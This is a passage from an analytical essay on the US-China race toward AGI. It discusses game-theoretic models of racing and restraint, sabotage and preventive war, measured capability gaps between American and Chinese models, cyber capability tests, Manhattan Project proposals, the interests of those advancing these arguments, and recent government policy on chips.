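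| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but their revised figures show only that it is no longer strictly dominant. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back becomes the better choice only if mutual restraint brings benefits of its own, as they argue cooperation would. On Katzke and Futerman's figures, by contrast, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

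Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that starts racing to build AGI may convince others that they must race too. The belief that a race is unavoidable would then be self-fulfilling, whether or not AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage.

### Sabotage and preventive war

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The methods range from covertly degrading a model's training to attacking data centres with missiles. They think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be especially exposed, because satellites could easily find it and China would not wait to be dominated. A simple game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also leads to sabotage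 when the United States and China play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation would bring more growth.

The threat of sabotage could restrain a race, but perhaps not for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips would eventually make it possible to build dangerous systems without giant data centres. If defences against hacking improved, only missiles would remain a threat. Deterrence also requires each government to know that its rivals regard a project to build such systems as intolerable. A leader who thought of the project as ordinary research might go ahead without realising that rivals would not tolerate it.

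Preventive war is the extreme case, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this becomes less likely as AI improves. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme. Since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

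On the other side, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion was visibly under way. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a cause of tension.

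Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up. Kreps's remedy depends on openness, which a race discourages because each side has discoveries to protect.

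### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

It seems natural to expect that a large enough risk of disaster would stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a model in which it does not. Two states can deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. Let V be the value of the prize, S the share that goes to the state that comes second, I the leader's investment, π the probability that the AGI is safe, and D the cost of catastrophe to each state. The expected payoffs are:

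leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same term for catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because the follower suffers as much as the leader. The term cancels when a state compares leading with following, so the state prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's whole payoff, including the risk of catastrophe, is above zero. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which a state prefers to lead but expects to lose by doing so.

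Suppose the investment is 10, the AGI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, and the state that comes second gets nothing. A state prefers to lead if the prize is worth more than about 14, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 443. Doubling the loss from catastrophe raises the threshold for deployment to about 871 and leaves the threshold for leading at about 14. If the two states shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first.

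Under nuclear deterrence, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the destruction war would cause counts only against attacking. In Tan's model, a state that holds back has no such protection. Fear of catastrophe may even speed up the race, because a state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to deploy first, and that reason is stronger the worse the catastrophe would be.

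The result depends on the assumption that a state cannot reduce the risk by holding back. Suppose instead that the rival is already racing, and that the probability of catastrophe is 30 per cent if it races alone and 32 per cent if both race. Catastrophe again counts as a loss of 1,000. If both race and avoid catastrophe, they finish level and neither gains nor loses. A state that holds back comes second, but loses by doing so only if there is no catastrophe. These figures are also invented for illustration.

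| Cost of coming second | Payoff from racing | Payoff from holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −(32% × 1,000) = −320 | −(30% × 1,000) − (70% × 100) = −370 | Race |
| 10 | −(32% × 1,000) = −320 | −(30% × 1,000) − (70% × 10) = −307 | Hold back |

The technology and the rival's behaviour are the same in both rows. The rows differ only in the loss expected from coming second, and racing becomes the better choice once that expected loss exceeds about 29. The size of the catastrophe also matters. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000, holding back would yield −3,070 and racing −3,200, even with a loss of 100 from coming second.

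Such models can show what follows from a belief but not whether it is true. Tan sets the second state's share close to zero because he assumes that the winner would dominate, so his result is not evidence that it would. He contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In their model, states choose before a race has begun, whereas in his the race is already under way. Both results can be correct given their assumptions. Whether the loss from coming second would be 100 or 10 has to be established outside the models, because it depends on how quickly rivals can catch up, what AI can do to a nuclear arsenal and how fast factories can turn designs into weapons.

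## The record since 2024: AI leads, interests and government conduct

A lead in AI can be decisive only if it lasts long enough to use. Analysts have tracked the American lead over China since 2023, but none of the models they compare is a superintelligence. Their figures show how quickly a rival can follow, but are weaker evidence of how much a lead would help in a war.

### How far ahead the United States is

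The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index. By that measure, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. In September 2026, Volz and Metz reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months.

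CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated a lag of about eight months when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method treats models as students sitting an examination. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model therefore has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then compared the trend of the best American models with that of the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

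The strongest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 12. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. But the gap varied widely between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
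| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond; DeepSeek's score estimated from a sample) | 71% | 32% |

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not easily train for. Its estimate is also close to Epoch's, which matters because CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

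The gap then seemed to close. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. In October a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). But a month later *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

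Analysts disagree partly because they calculate the gap differently. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can measure back to the next American model above it, to the next one below it, or between two fitted trend lines, and that each method gives a different number of months. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7 per cent gap in scores between the best American and Chinese models, but converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

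A lead of six to eight months is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted, but it is within the range he thought could be decisive. It also matches the lead in Bostrom's worked example, where the outcome depended on how long the fast final stretch lasted. The measurements therefore cannot settle the question, because both sides can accept them and still disagree about takeoff.

### How much of China's progress is copied

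The size of the lead also depends on what the leader lets others use. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage and the distillation of American models. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and is comparatively easy to prevent.

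The size of that effect is uncertain. American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, but the accusation does not show how much distillation contributed to those companies' progress.

If distillation explains much of China's progress, rivals can follow closely for as long as American companies sell access to their best models. But distillation alone would not take them past the leader, and they would fall further behind if the leader kept its best models to itself. Aschenbrenner's scenario assumes that the leader does this, so today's gap may be a poor guide to the gap during an intelligence explosion.

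### A jump in hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, because it was so good at hacking. Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, called the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws unprecedented.

Three months later, the British and American testing institutes compared a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of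 their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Hacking is one of the few ways Aschenbrenner thought a short lead could defeat a rival without years of manufacturing, so this gap is more relevant to his claim than a gap in mathematics scores. But Kimi K3, which anyone can now download, finished the network attack in one of its ten attempts, against six or seven for the best models. The simulated network was also deliberately built with a way in, and it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Breaking into such a network is much easier than disabling a nuclear arsenal whose computers are cut off from outside networks. Mythos also went first to organisations that used it for defence, which can partly offset a jump in attack capability.

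Wright describes a podcast about Mythos in which Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the case had reaffirmed the importance of an American lead. Neither he nor Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, raised the possibility of an agreement on AI cyberweapons. Their former colleague Chris McGuire called AI models "the decisive offensive and defensive tools in cyber space" and urged tighter controls on chips. But McGuire's claim concerns only cyber conflict, and a country could lead in hacking for years without being able to dictate terms to a nuclear power.

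### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further in November 2024, when the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". According to the government technology site MeriTalk, the commission wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating and Congress to allow long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

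The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This conflates AGI with superintelligence, but the usual argument for dominance applies only to superintelligence.

The commission also offered very little evidence of a race. Its report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but mentioned AGI only in the parts that recommended the programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report did not support this claim. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan. It also called for AI laws and ethical rules. Those are the goals of a government that wants a strong industry, and they do not require AGI. But the plan was seven years old when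 the report came out, and it would not have mentioned a secret programme.

Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview with Axios in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with its R1 model. Michael Kuiken said the United States should assume it might be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. Asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese. Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about too little regulation.

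Kuiken had a point about surprise, since American analysts had also underestimated the Soviet atomic project. But R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a good model cheaply, not that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. Kuiken's rule also makes a lack of evidence a reason to race, so no intelligence about China could ever count against racing. The missile gap of the 1950s shows that a government can build up its weapons in response to an opponent it has misjudged.

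Congress did not create the programme in the form the commission proposed. *Situational Awareness* had predicted a similar programme. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of its forecasts, found that by May 2026 most of the technology and energy forecasts were holding up but most of the political ones were not. The leading laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI.

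### Who gains from the argument

The commission's proposal would have sent public money to AI and data centre companies, so those companies had a reason to welcome it. That is not evidence that any commissioner stood to profit.

Aschenbrenner's interest is easier to identify, because he launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes an interview in which he said that an investor could "maybe make 100x" if markets came to expect AGI. His fund gains if people believe that AGI is near, but not obviously if they believe that it will decide wars. He also proposed that the government take over the leading laboratories, which could hurt investors in them. He also says he gave up close to a million dollars of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He seems to believe his forecast and to have invested accordingly.

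Companies that want lighter regulation can use the race more directly, as an argument for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters said the ban was necessary to avoid losing to China.

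Abiri replies that deregulation cannot provide lasting security because the lead it creates soon disappears. He notes that the performance gap fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. This is a good answer to someone who wants a permanent lead, but not to Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few months at the right moment would be enough. But even on Aschenbrenner's view, the leader has to protect its models from theft, and a company free of security rules might not do so.

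In his 2026 essay *We must pace the frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing down, but only by as much as American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If those projects pulled ahead, he writes, they would be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from measures that held them back. But the essay also asks American companies to slow down, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't care only about growth, though a slowdown shared with its competitors would weaken its competitive position less than slowing alone.

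Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger without demonstrating it. He points out that drones need minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and supply lines, and that China might lead in some of these while the United States led in models. He asks how a small advantage on a leaderboard would become military domination, and whether it would survive the next model release. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This charge is not quite fair, because in the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risk of misalignment and would threaten democracies only if they avoided it. Bauschard's complaint that Amodei leaves out the steps from an AI lead to military domination is stronger. Aschenbrenner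 supports the same link, from capability to usable power, mainly with an analogy to the Gulf War.

People on the other side of the debate have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, has called for dialogue between the two countries about systems like Mythos. Wright, who favours such dialogue, was promoting a book on AI when he criticised the officials who ignored the idea. Moonshot and DeepSeek gain customers when people believe that China has caught up. These interests don't show that a claim is false, and neither do those Snyder found in the armies of 1914.

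### What governments have done

In November 2025 President Trump issued an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which put the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on scientific research with AI. The order compared the effort with the Manhattan Project. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), the historian Adam Tooze argues that the comparison is meant both to create urgency and to reassure, and that it is too tidy because the technology came out of private search and advertising companies. The comparison evokes a race for a decisive weapon, but a government would have reason to speed up science whether or not it expected AGI.

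Chip policy is a better test, because a government that thought the first AGI would bring a decisive advantage would be very reluctant to sell its rival the means to build it. The Trump administration has roughly chosen to sell. It scrapped a broad set of export rules in May 2025, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China chips equivalent to its powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, as *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recounts. Advocates could argue that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but it is hard to imagine Joffre, who measured delay in miles of lost French territory, accepting a similar argument for selling railway engines to the German army.

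The policy later became stricter. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the progress of Chinese models had brought new threats from the administration and accusations that the models relied on stolen intellectual property. Chinese companies had been using advanced chips abroad without importing them, but since 19 November an American rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Belief in a decisive advantage would explain this change, but so would commercial rivalry or worry about Chinese hacking and weapons.

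Whatever their motive, chip controls could create the kind of window that Van Evera thought dangerous. Wright warns that if the American lead persists as AI gets close to making dominance possible, China will have a growing incentive to attack first, perhaps by striking Taiwan. Taiwan's factories make advanced chips that American controls keep from China. Bauschard makes the same point about an overwhelming American lead. Both describe what China might do, not what it has done. Of the five dangers, windows and secrecy have the clearest counterparts so far, and the secrecy comes mostly from companies that withhold their strongest models. Governments have also begun to use AI in war, and Palantir's software helped process American target lists in the war with Iran. This use does not show that governments expect AI to be decisive, because armies adopt useful tools either way.

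Chinese conduct looks less like an all-or-nothing race. Moonshot lets anyone, including Americans, download its best models, and a state that expected the first AGI to bring world domination would have good reason to stop it. Since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. But Moonshot may publish its models simply to win customers while it is behind, and Beijing could forbid this once the models became more dangerous. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different course of Chinese developers both to constraints on their industry and to the government's priorities. If the constraints matter more, China may be running a different race only because it lacks the means to run the American one.

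The two governments have also talked. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, a possible agreement on the pace of AI development attracted more attention than Taiwan or tariffs, but Volz and Metz reported low expectations of a serious agreement. The analysts they consulted said both sides saw the race as decisive for gaining a military, technological and economic advantage. Such an advantage is much less than world domination, and a government can want it badly without believing that the loser would never recover.
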